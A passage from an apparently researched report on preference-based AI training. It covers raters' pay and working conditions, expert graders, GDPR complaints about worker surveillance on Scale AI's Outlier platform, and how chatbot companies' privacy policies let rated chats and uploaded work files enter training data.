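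Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly wage. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting lower the effective rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight lower it to $11.76. Of the 22 people who had calculated their own effective rate, 16 believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

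Getting and keeping the work also takes unpaid time. More than half of respondents said they received no pay for taking qualification tests, and one worker described passing the tests and then getting no tasks. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Vendors often suspend people automatically when a metric drops, and one former rater for Scale AI's platform Outlier was reinstated after three months only because a manager intervened.

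Many respondents did not understand how their employer judged them. Only 14% called the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. One GlobalLogic rater said they received almost no training but had to be 97% accurate. Most respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said that raters might be paid for only five minutes to review a three-hour video. They would then have to guess or do the rest of the review unpaid.

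The researchers' headline figure, that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, is weaker than it looks because it counts everyone who did not answer "never". The share who said this happened at least weekly was 46%, which still means a lot of judgements made without adequate preparation.

The study also records what people like about the job. Respondents valued working from home and setting their own hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third reported a disability. One contractor on Google projects had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid another infection. Others fitted the work around caring for small children. Several had made friends with colleagues they knew only online, and some took pride in learning to evaluate a model well.

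### How clients shape the contracts

Google replied to the raters that their employer sets their conditions. Silva disputes this in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an analysis for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies. The analysis relies on media reports, union statements and company publications, so its findings about contract terms are mostly second-hand.

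Silva counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google appears to use 15 of them. Some employ their workers, while others are platforms that treat workers as independent contractors and pay them for each task the client accepts. *Intercept Brasil* reported in 2024 that one platform Google used required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Silva also writes that Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 companies and scored all of them below 5 out of 10. Sama, one of the 30, scored 5 in 2023, so either its score has since fallen or Silva missed it.

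According to the analysis, an intermediary can depend on a single client for between 14% and 48% of its revenue, while the client usually has several other suppliers. Appen, whose raters worked on Google's AI, received about 30% of its revenue from Google. In 2024, a year after those raters won a raise, Google ended the contract, citing efficiency. Appen then cut at least 100 of its own employees, and the number of raters who lost work is unknown. This shows why a rater's employer may have little freedom to grant a raise, although it does not prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise.

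Raters feel the same pressure in their daily work. A contractor on a Google project told the union's researchers that a manager had warned raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

Appen told SOMO that it now pays everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said it has safeguards to ensure the same. Neither commitment covers what happens to workers when the company loses a client.

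### Why developers now pay experts

A generalist can judge which of two birthday poems is nicer, but as models improve, more of the mistakes that matter are ones only a specialist would notice, such as a misstated drug interaction or a missing contract clause. Developers have therefore moved part of their spending to lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals.

These experts often write marking schemes as well as grade answers. 科技迷M (2026) explains why in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"). Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can run their code and check whether it works, so they can learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, and chatbots trained on people's ratings had become better at sounding clever than at being reliable. Developers responded by paying professionals to define good work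 in detail. An expert writes a realistic request, an ideal answer and a long list of criteria. Another person or a model can then check any number of new answers against the list, and the result can serve as the reward in training.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, one of the largest companies in this market, as a recruitment platform in 2023. It reached a valuation of $10 billion and says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. On the British platform Prolific, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers.

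Those are at the high end of the pay range. AITraining.jobs, a job board that also finds experts for AI companies, reported a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Its *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that profession does little to determine pay. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

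### What the high rates leave out

An advertised hourly rate doesn't guarantee more than one hour of work. A median of advertised rates also gives a $400 listing that hires two people the same weight as a $20 listing that hires two hundred. Actual earnings can vary widely too. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much from an hour of such work as another contractor did in a week.

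The union's survey measured both wages and hours, but few of its respondents were highly paid specialists. The independent contractors in the survey, whose status most resembles the experts', had a median wage of $20.50. That is well below the $50 median on the job board, though the two figures cover different years and different kinds of work.

An expert trainer's income depends at least as much on hours as on the hourly rate. Someone paid $50 an hour would have to work about 23 weeks to earn what a GlobalLogic super rater, at the average wage of $21.85, would earn in a full year of the same weekly hours. An expert whose projects ran out sooner would have earned more in the job that GlobalLogic's raters were protesting about.

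Projects can end within days of a worker joining. 科技迷M tells of Katya, a former journalist who blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her marketing work. She clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but found Mercor's site suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got a message inviting her to apply to Mercor, and did. The company added her to a project where several hundred people were writing requests, ideal answers and marking criteria. No one told her which company the work was for, but she liked it and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted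 and worked until she had to sleep.

Katya's case is not unusual. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar precariousness among people earning $150 an hour and more, including recent graduates and professionals who had lost other jobs. Whether high pay ends exploitation depends a good deal on who receives it. A lawyer with a full-time practice who grades answers on Saturdays loses some extra income when a project closes and can refuse the next one, which Katya could not easily do. Paying $45 an hour probably ends exploitation if the word means underpayment, but much less clearly if it means profiting from people's lack of alternatives.

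Flexible hours are a benefit, and they may be what allows some people with disabilities or young children to work at all. A law that turned every rating task into a fixed eight-hour shift would hurt them. But companies can let raters choose their hours without making them wait unpaid or dismissing them without notice. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help through Accenture negotiated a contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. Such terms suit a long contract better than a week-long project, where a guaranteed minimum of paid hours might help more.

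Pay also does not change the purpose of the work. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One rater on Google projects had graded AI answers about grading AI answers. Internal documents that WIRED saw suggest GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could take over rating, though they do not establish that this caused the August dismissals. A contractor for Mercor was teaching a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would.

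These fears and intentions do not measure how many jobs disappear. One senior rater in the survey pointed to forecasts that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Still, a professional who sees the danger can do little to avert it. If one lawyer refuses to write the marking scheme, another will accept, and the first will lose the fee without protecting the profession.

### What came from crowd work and what changed

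Preference-based training inherited the low pay, unpaid waiting, unexplained suspensions and sudden loss of work. Mechanical Turk workers had these problems before RLHF reached language models, and some of the union's respondents still have them on that platform. Removing the preference step would not end them, since Google would still need people to rate search results. The familiar remedies still apply: pay for all working time, clear rules, a way to appeal and the right to organise. Their main weakness, also familiar, is that the client can move the work to another supplier, so they need to bind the client too.

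Expert grading changed the harm that workers face from being replaced by a machine. People who labelled pictures for ImageNet were also teaching a machine to do their task, but few of them had a career in it. An expert's marking scheme can help automate an occupation that took years to learn, and it remains usable after the contract ends. Without the preference step, models could still learn from what lawyers or recruiters had published, but they would lack a detailed account of how professionals judge each other's work. Colleagues who never graded an answer are also at risk, and a higher hourly rate for the grader does not compensate them.

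## Surveillance complaints against Scale AI's Outlier platform

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over how its Outlier platform monitors its workers. Outlier's contributors write prompts and rank and correct chatbot answers, often in fields such as physics and programming. Scale classes them as independent contractors and pays them by the task. Like Mercor's experts, they work remotely, so Scale gets most of its information about them through a web browser.

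noyb filed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. France, Italy and the Netherlands received one each, and Austria received two. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that a company with a main office in the EU would normally answer to one lead regulator. Scale has no such office, so four authorities now have much the same questions to decide.

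### The allegations

Outlier's pages load scripts from other companies, and noyb alleges that these scripts track contributors unlawfully. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) lists TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig and Datadog among the services that allegedly receive IP addresses, identifiers and details of the page a contributor has open. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Facebook's parent company, Meta, has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025 and is also one of its customers.

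Some of the alleged tracking recorded much more than page visits. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint concerns a tool called Fullstory, which allegedly logged cursor activity and keyboard input while contacting a server every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session.

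Contributors also have to submit identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, an identity verification company. noyb calls these checks invasive and says that Outlier repeats them without explanation. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person, so a company needs a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent, to use it.

The last and simplest grievance concerns unanswered data requests. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints describe four workers who requested their data from Outlier between December 2025 and May 2026 and never got a reply. Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond, or up to three if a request is complex. Even for a request sent on 31 May, the longest deadline would have passed eight weeks before noyb filed. Scale could still show that it replied, but if it did not, it has little defence.

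### How the researchers recorded the tracking

Much of the technical evidence comes from two of noyb's partners: DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software on behalf of gig workers. They published their report, *Surveillance at Scale*, on 15 October.

Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, gives the fullest description of the researchers' method. ChatGPT-6 wrote the text, so its details deserve some caution. The researchers interviewed about 35 workers in 13 European countries, read 94 annotation manuals and analysed browser traffic from 11 workers.

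A browser can log every request a web page makes, including its destination address, the time and often the data sent. An analyst can search the log from a work session for addresses that don't belong to Outlier and identify the companies that own them. The Dutch complainant made such a log on 22 May 2026. According to EconoTimes, it recorded traffic to trackers from seven services, including Google, LinkedIn and Fullstory.

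Session replay tools such as Fullstory usually record changes to the page rather than film the screen. They copy the page's structure once, then log each later change, cursor movement and key press with its time. Playing these events back in order reproduces the session. A company can set such tools to mask typed text, so a log of keyboard activity may not show what someone typed. A regulator would want to know how Scale had configured Fullstory.

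The logs are good evidence that the connections happened, and anyone with an Outlier account could try to repeat the test, but they are weaker evidence that the connections were illegal. Outlier's cookie policy says contributors can choose which kinds of cookies to accept. A traffic log does not by itself show what a worker had chosen, and it cannot show what the recipient did with the data. A regulator can demand Scale's consent records and server settings, which could supply both missing facts.

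The number of trackers is uncertain. Carrer (2026) reports 16 in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and surveilled"), while Reuters found references to as many as 19 in the complaints. The difference matters little to the legal argument because one unlawful tracker would be enough.

The accounts differ more seriously on where the data goes. Carrer reports that the tools send data to AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Hetzscholdt's text, however, both companies are on Persona's list of possible subcontractors, which Persona marks as conditional because not every service uses every company listed. Regulators therefore have reason to ask whether any contributor's passport or facial data reached an AI developer, but the list does not show that it did.

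The researchers also had a legal campaign in mind. Le Bonniec (2024), a sociologist at DiPLab, had argued two years earlier that unions and consumer groups should use data protection rights together against the AI industry. A project with this aim may attract unhappy workers, which is a reason to be careful with the interviews but matters much less for the traffic logs.

### Scale's answer

Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its data practices and that contributors must consent to them. It said it needs its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. On some projects a separate tool records time and screen activity, and contributors choose to turn it on. Scale also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

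Scale is right that it discloses a lot, but disclosure alone does not make a practice lawful. According to Popular AI, Scale's March 2026 privacy policy mentions identity documents, selfies, facial measurements, activity records and cookies. The policy also mentions sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which is close to what noyb objects to. Under EU rules, a website generally needs consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly require. A work platform can run without an advertising pixel, so using one would generally require consent.

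The claim about consent is harder to accept for the screen recording tool. Scale stated in its notice of 19 August 2026 that it does not rely on consent under the GDPR for this monitoring, but on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. A contributor who accepts the browser's screen-sharing prompt is therefore giving only technical permission. Contributors may refuse, but they then cannot start or continue a paid session on a project that requires monitoring.

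This may be the more honest legal position, because consent has to be free and a person who needs the money is not very free to decline. Scale will have the same difficulty if it relies on consent to defend the face checks, and a regulator may ask whether contributors had another way to prove their identity.

No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November, according to Popular AI. noyb has asked for investigations and fines, and its announcement gave no date for a decision.

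### Why platforms check who is working

Outlier has reason to distrust some of its contributors. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work. Pay often depends on where a contributor lives, so people in countries such as India and the Philippines buy accounts registered to Europeans or Americans. Fraudsters use residents' personal details to open the accounts, which they trade on Facebook.

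A client that has paid for a German lawyer's opinion of a contract clause cannot know whether it got one, even if the account's buyer does the work well, and a real German may find income under their name that they never earned. A single identity check at registration does not stop this trade, because a seller can pass it and then hand over the password. This is the best argument for repeating the checks, and noyb's complaint that Outlier repeats them without explanation would be somewhat weaker if Outlier explained them.

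Platforms also worry that annotators let a chatbot do the work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired people on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. They combined a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries with keystroke records that showed who had pasted text. The sample was only a few dozen summaries, and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

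A larger team led by Veselovsky then tested ways to stop crowd workers from using chatbots, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). Around 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about chatbots. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half. However, summaries from workers who had been asked not to use chatbots contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. The experiments date from 2023, and chatbots are now far better and more widely used, so today's rate could be quite different.

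Neither study measured preference ranking. A ranking takes only a click or two, so a lazy rater saves less time by asking a chatbot, but a dishonest ranking is also harder to catch because it leaves no text to examine. If many raters ask a chatbot, a developer who thinks it is paying for human judgement is partly getting AI feedback from a model it did not choose. Developers do not always object. Lauzon, the Google super rater, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something.

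Platforms also create some of the pressure to cheat. Workers told DiPLab that tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes and that going over halved their pay. Le Bonniec told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That is about one task every seven minutes without sleep, or every five minutes with eight hours of sleep. Some workers very likely responded by skimming, sharing an account or using a chatbot.

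### Data quality against privacy

Cheating by raters can reduce the value of the data a developer gets, and a model trained on careless judgements can harm users. Even so, a monitoring tool is justified only if it helps with a particular problem, and the tools in the complaints differ a lot in how much they help.

Of the practices in the complaints, the advertising trackers are the hardest to justify as fraud prevention. Comparing a contributor's face with the photograph on file helps to detect a sold account. Screen images help to establish whether contributors worked the hours they billed, and may show a chatbot in another window. A record of paste events can reveal copied answers. An advertising pixel does none of this. Outlier recruits heavily on social media, so Scale might use a pixel to learn which advertisement brought in a new contributor, but that would at most justify a pixel on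 the sign-up page.

Even the more useful tools can collect too much. Scale's screen monitoring takes an image about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale says the images can include other tabs, notifications, personal content and information about third parties. The tool does not record webcam footage, microphone audio or keystrokes that are not visible on the screen. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. These limits offer some protection, but they apply only to this tool, not to the web trackers.

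Automated detection can then lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. This is risky for honest workers because there are so many images. Suppose the software wrongly flags one image in 10,000. Someone who works 30 monitored hours a week produces 1,800 images, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1800} \approx 0.16.$$

Over ten weeks it is about 83%. The error rate here is invented, and real errors would probably cluster around certain people and programs instead of occurring at random. Even a detector that is almost always right about an image can be wrong about a large share of workers, so a person should review the evidence before anyone loses pay.

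Platforms can use less intrusive checks. They can disable pasting in the answer box, which doesn't require recording anything else on the screen. They can mix in test items with known answers or give the same item to several people. They can also allow more time and drop the bonuses for speed.

Test items and agreement checks work worse for preferences than for older labelling tasks. A picture either contains a dog or does not, so an annotator who keeps getting it wrong is easy to spot. Honest preference raters often disagree with each other, so a rater who often departs from the expected answer may be careless or have different tastes. Someone who pastes both answers into a chatbot may agree with the majority very reliably. A platform that cannot judge the quality of the work from the ratings has a stronger motive to monitor raters as they work.

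That is an argument for some monitoring of the task itself, but a poor one for monitoring everything else on a contributor's screen. Closer monitoring also lowers quality if raters become afraid to spend time on a hard question.

### Older crowd work and recent leaks

Crowd workers had privacy problems long before RLHF. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) reported one of the best known. Many researchers treated the identifier that Mechanical Turk gave each worker as anonymous, but Amazon also used it for the worker's customer account. Anyone who put it into the address of an Amazon profile page, or into a search engine, might find the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes a name and photograph. A researcher who published a dataset with the identifiers left in could therefore expose what a named person had said about their health or politics.

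Amazon's design exposed those workers by accident, while noyb accuses Scale of installing tools designed to collect data. That kind of monitoring is also old, and it isn't specific to chatbot training. Upwork, the freelance site where OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's raters, has long given clients who pay by the hour a screenshot of the freelancer's screen roughly every ten minutes. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine ordinary workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine shared identifying details, such as names and email addresses, with third parties. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were among the recipients.

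Data that a company collects to catch cheats can also leak. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents listed contractors' private email addresses, pay and suspected cheating. An honest contributor listed as a suspected cheat could have lost their reputation without learning why. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

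In March 2026 Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have the company's data. TechCrunch saw a sample that included what appeared to be videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The group's wider claims are less certain than the incident.

These cases make the length of storage important. Outlier's policy allows the company to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction with it. Someone who works for two days and leaves could still have a passport image on file two years later. The theft of facial data is hard to remedy because people can't change their face as they would a password.

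### What new law would add

The complaints rest on the GDPR, which already applies to Scale's European contributors. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is more specific. It covers online platform work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform's owner is elsewhere.

Under the directive, the law presumes an employment relationship if the facts point to control and direction by the platform, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Scale can point out that Outlier contributors choose when to log in. But Carrer describes Outlier releasing tasks in batches that several workers see at once, with each task going to the first person to click. Clara, the pseudonym of a contributor who spent two years there, said she had to hurry or others would take the work. In Le Bonniec's view,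 "You work when the platform wants you to". National courts would have to decide whether competition for scarce tasks amounts to control, and the answer could differ between countries.

The rules on data and automated management are likely to matter more to raters, because they also protect genuine freelancers. A platform must tell people about its automated monitoring and decision systems. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand reasons and a review. If Scale's software suspends people in Europe based on a screen image, with no human decision, Scale would have to change that practice.

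Platforms may not use these systems to process private conversations, or to collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. A screenshot that captures a message from a friend could easily cause problems under the first rule. To protect privacy, the directive also bars platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data. It does not bar checking a face against a photograph the same person supplied earlier, so Persona's basic check could remain legal under the directive. But a platform could not search all its contributors' faces to find one person who runs ten accounts, even though this is a fairly effective way to catch fraud.

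A directive binds governments first, so in a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce its terms directly against a private company such as Scale and must rely on the GDPR and existing labour law. The Progressive Post also warns that the directive gives national legislators broad discretion, which could make enforcement fragmented or ineffective.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026. It covers online data labelling. The draft that delegates negotiated dealt with the classification of workers, automated systems and personal data, much as the directive does. The convention could apply more widely than the directive, since Kenya or the Philippines could ratify it. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a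 year after the second ratification. Under that rule, No. 193 cannot take effect before June 2027.

### An old harm with a stronger motive

If noyb's allegations are correct, preference-based training inherited this harm. Employers and freelance sites recorded workers' screens before anyone trained a chatbot on preferences, and workplace software already sent workers' details to advertising companies. Scale would have the same tools and much the same reasons to monitor its contributors if they only wrote example answers, which are easier to fake with a chatbot than rankings are.

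The preference step may still increase monitoring, because a ranking is hard to check by looking at it. If so, it alters part of the inherited harm, but so far this is only an argument about incentives. Testing it would require comparing how closely Outlier monitors ranking projects with how closely it monitors other projects that pay the same.

Data protection law should work as well for Outlier as it does for other platforms. Italy's regulator, which received one of the five complaints, fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021 over incentives that Le Bonniec considers similar to Outlier's. The unanswered access requests may be the best place for a regulator to start, because they are easy to verify and a worker who cannot see the data Outlier holds has little hope of contesting a suspension based on it.

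## Users' chats and contractors' work files as training material

Outlier's contributors know that they are producing training data. People who use a chatbot at home can also produce it, unpaid and usually while trying to do something else.

Lambert describes two common ways for chatbots to collect judgements from users. One is a thumbs up or down beneath an answer. This rates a single answer rather than comparing two, but some training methods can learn from it directly. The other is a choice between two answers to the same question, which is what a paid rater does. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and the company trains on which one the user selects, so it doesn't need to ask for a judgement.

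Stored conversations are useful for preference-based training even if the user never rates anything, because a developer can take a question from an old chat, sample two new answers and have a rater or a model compare them.

Outsiders usually can't tell which ratings end up in training. Lambert notes that some companies may use ratings only to compare models. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen that asks a user to pick one of two answers, and say only that they "presume" the choice will train a reward model. People can also manipulate feedback that a company collects openly, since anyone with an account can submit it.

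### What a rating attaches to

Suppose a woman spends an evening asking a chatbot about her divorce. She names her husband, describes his drinking and pastes in a message from their daughter's doctor. In her twentieth request, she asks it to write an email to a lawyer. The email is good, so she clicks the thumbs up.

In the notation of the first section, the email is $y$, and $x$ is everything the model was given before it wrote the email, including the nineteen earlier exchanges. Lambert writes that developers commonly treat the earlier turns of a conversation as one prompt. This makes technical sense, because nobody can judge whether the email suits her situation without knowing what it is. Training normally leaves the earlier turns out of the loss, so it doesn't directly teach the model to write them, but the developer still has to store and process them.

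When a user clicks to show that she likes an email a chatbot wrote for her, the click can also put a doctor's message from the same chat in a training set. A developer could let her send only the last exchange, or a copy with the names removed, though some ratings would then be less useful.

### What the Stanford researchers found

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six American developers told users about such practices. The Stanford team gathered 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly the versions in force in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find further notices. They coded the text by hand, using categories drawn mostly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the United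 States. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

The team concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers were generally exempt. The evidence was weaker for Amazon, because its policies did not address the question and the team relied on a notice inside the chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Four companies appeared to train on minors' chats, though Google asked teenagers to opt in first. Important facts were often missing from the main policy, and the team had to read six documents for OpenAI.

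The study covers what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its text, Google gave no clear way to opt out, but its summary table lists one. The text also says that every developer seems to keep some chats indefinitely, but the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Some of this is probably because the policies are vague, and ordinary users would find them even harder to understand.

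Anthropic made the biggest change around that time. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless its systems had flagged them or the user had opted in or reported them, for example through the feedback buttons. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes the notice that existing users saw, which had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch already set to "On". Anthropic's help pages now refer to users who "choose to allow" training, which overstates the choice made by anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch.

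The default has since become standard. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as chatbots that collect conversations to improve their answers.

### The policies in late 2026

The table compares three developers' consumer terms. Its sources are Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy and its help page *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with the attached questions and answers. The entry on human review at OpenAI comes from King and colleagues.

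| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | May train on chats | May train on chats on Free, Plus and Pro plans | May train on chats while "Keep activity" is on |
| Opting out | Stops future training on old and new chats | Stops training on new chats | Stops training on future chats |
| Storage | Up to 5 years for training; within 30 days, the company erases chats the user deletes | Saved chats stay in the history; temporary chats last up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off |
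| Human review | Safety review of flagged chats | Reviewers may read chats for training | Reviewers read a subset, which Google keeps for up to 3 years |
| Rated chats after opting out | Whole conversation, for up to 5 years | Whole conversation may go into training | Feedback, the last 24 hours of chats, and uploads in them |

The last row matters most for preference data. All three companies let people opt out of training but make an exception for chats that people rate. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* presents this as a choice because rating is optional. That is fair if the screen makes clear, at the time of rating, what the click will send. Otherwise, the click is weak evidence that someone who has refused training now agrees to it for an entire conversation.

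Google's exception is the widest in one way. When "Keep activity" is off, feedback includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with any files and connected-app data in them. If the policy is read literally, a user who complains about a recipe could also submit that morning's conversation about a medical test. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the conversation. However, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone rates an answer in its commercial products, which many people use at work.

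Storage periods have become shorter in some respects. Anthropic used to keep feedback for ten years and now keeps it for five. Google's 18-month default is the one it adopted for search queries in 2020, after years of keeping them indefinitely, according to King and colleagues. But if a reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google may keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat.

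Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them, and Anthropic removes the user ID from feedback before using it. These steps alone do not remove a name typed into the chat. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw.

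Few people are likely to change the settings. King and colleagues cite research showing that most people keep defaults, especially for data flows they can't see. They also argue that OpenAI's name for its switch, "Improve the model for everyone", makes people feel guilty about turning it off.

### Files from past and current jobs

Developers also want examples of office work, which people rarely publish. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training data company, were asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. Storyboard18 lists Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories among the files the companies wanted. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors had to supply both the original request and the finished product.

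A manager's request and the document that satisfied it have the same form as a prompt and a good answer. They would suit instruction tuning, or the marking schemes that Mercor's experts write. They become preference data only if someone compares the document with a model's attempt at the same task. The reports mention training and evaluation, but not whether anyone makes this comparison.

OpenAI told contractors to remove private and proprietary information before uploading work files, and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to do it. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) said the company was "putting itself at great risk". The contractor has to decide what counts as confidential and could easily get it wrong.

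Contractors can agree to share information about themselves, but even careful ones can't waive other people's rights. For example, a consultant might upload a plan for closing a factory. The consultant's employer probably owns the document, and the client received it under a promise of confidentiality. The plan may also discuss which managers should lose their jobs. Those managers don't know about the upload, so they can't refuse it or ask for deletion. Taking out their names helps, but a colleague may still recognise them from a job title, a town and a date. The consultant also has a reason not to remove too much, since a plan without its details is a poor example of real work.

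RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* describes software that Meta put on its American staff's laptops in 2026 to collect training data for AI agents. The software records clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots without even the workers' own consent, because they cannot opt out. These recordings are demonstrations rather than preferences, but a screenshot of an inbox still shows other people's messages.

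### Consent in scraped datasets

Developers built scraped datasets by copying text and pictures from the web in bulk. Like the managers in the consultant's file, almost none of the people whose details they copied received a notice or a way to refuse. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition business this way. According to King and colleagues, European data protection authorities barred it from doing business across the EU because its commercial interest did not outweigh people's rights over their own faces. Scraped text has also included personal details from obscure pages and data breaches.

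Chatbot users have some advantages over people whose public posts were scraped. They have an account, a settings page and someone to complain to. California's privacy law covers chats but excludes most publicly available information, so a Californian can more easily ask a company to delete a conversation than a scraped forum post.

This does little for the other people in those chats, such as the husband and the doctor in the divorce example, who have no account through which to object. Google tells users to get permission before using someone's face or voice, and since July 2026 Anthropic's policy has made users responsible for having the necessary rights to what they upload. Such terms may settle who is to blame, but the doctor still isn't told what happened.

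Chats also raise the problem of purpose limitation, the principle that a company should use personal data only for the purpose it was collected for. Someone who describes an illness to a chatbot wants advice, and training is a different purpose. Companies deal with this by stating their purposes broadly. In Europe, Google's legal basis for improving its models with chats is mostly legitimate interests, which Scale also relies on for its screen monitoring. A user who disagrees therefore has a right to object but often no consent to withdraw.

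Where users can opt out of training, the effect depends on the company. Anthropic says it will stop using both old and new chats in future training. OpenAI promises this only for new chats, so it is unclear whether it will still train on older ones.

### Why deletion is hard after training

A company can easily erase a stored conversation if it can still find it. It may be unable to find a rated or reviewed chat if the link to the user's account has been cut to protect privacy. Erasing what a model has learned from the conversation is much harder. Anthropic tells users that their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

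A small example shows what deletion would have to undo. Suppose 100 users compare two answers and 60 choose answer A. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these choices exactly gives A a lead of $\log(60/40) \approx 0.405$. If one of the 60 withdraws, the lead should become $\log(59/40) \approx 0.389$, a correction that anyone with the tally can make.

A real reward model has no tally. It is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and in the simplest form of training, each comparison changes them by

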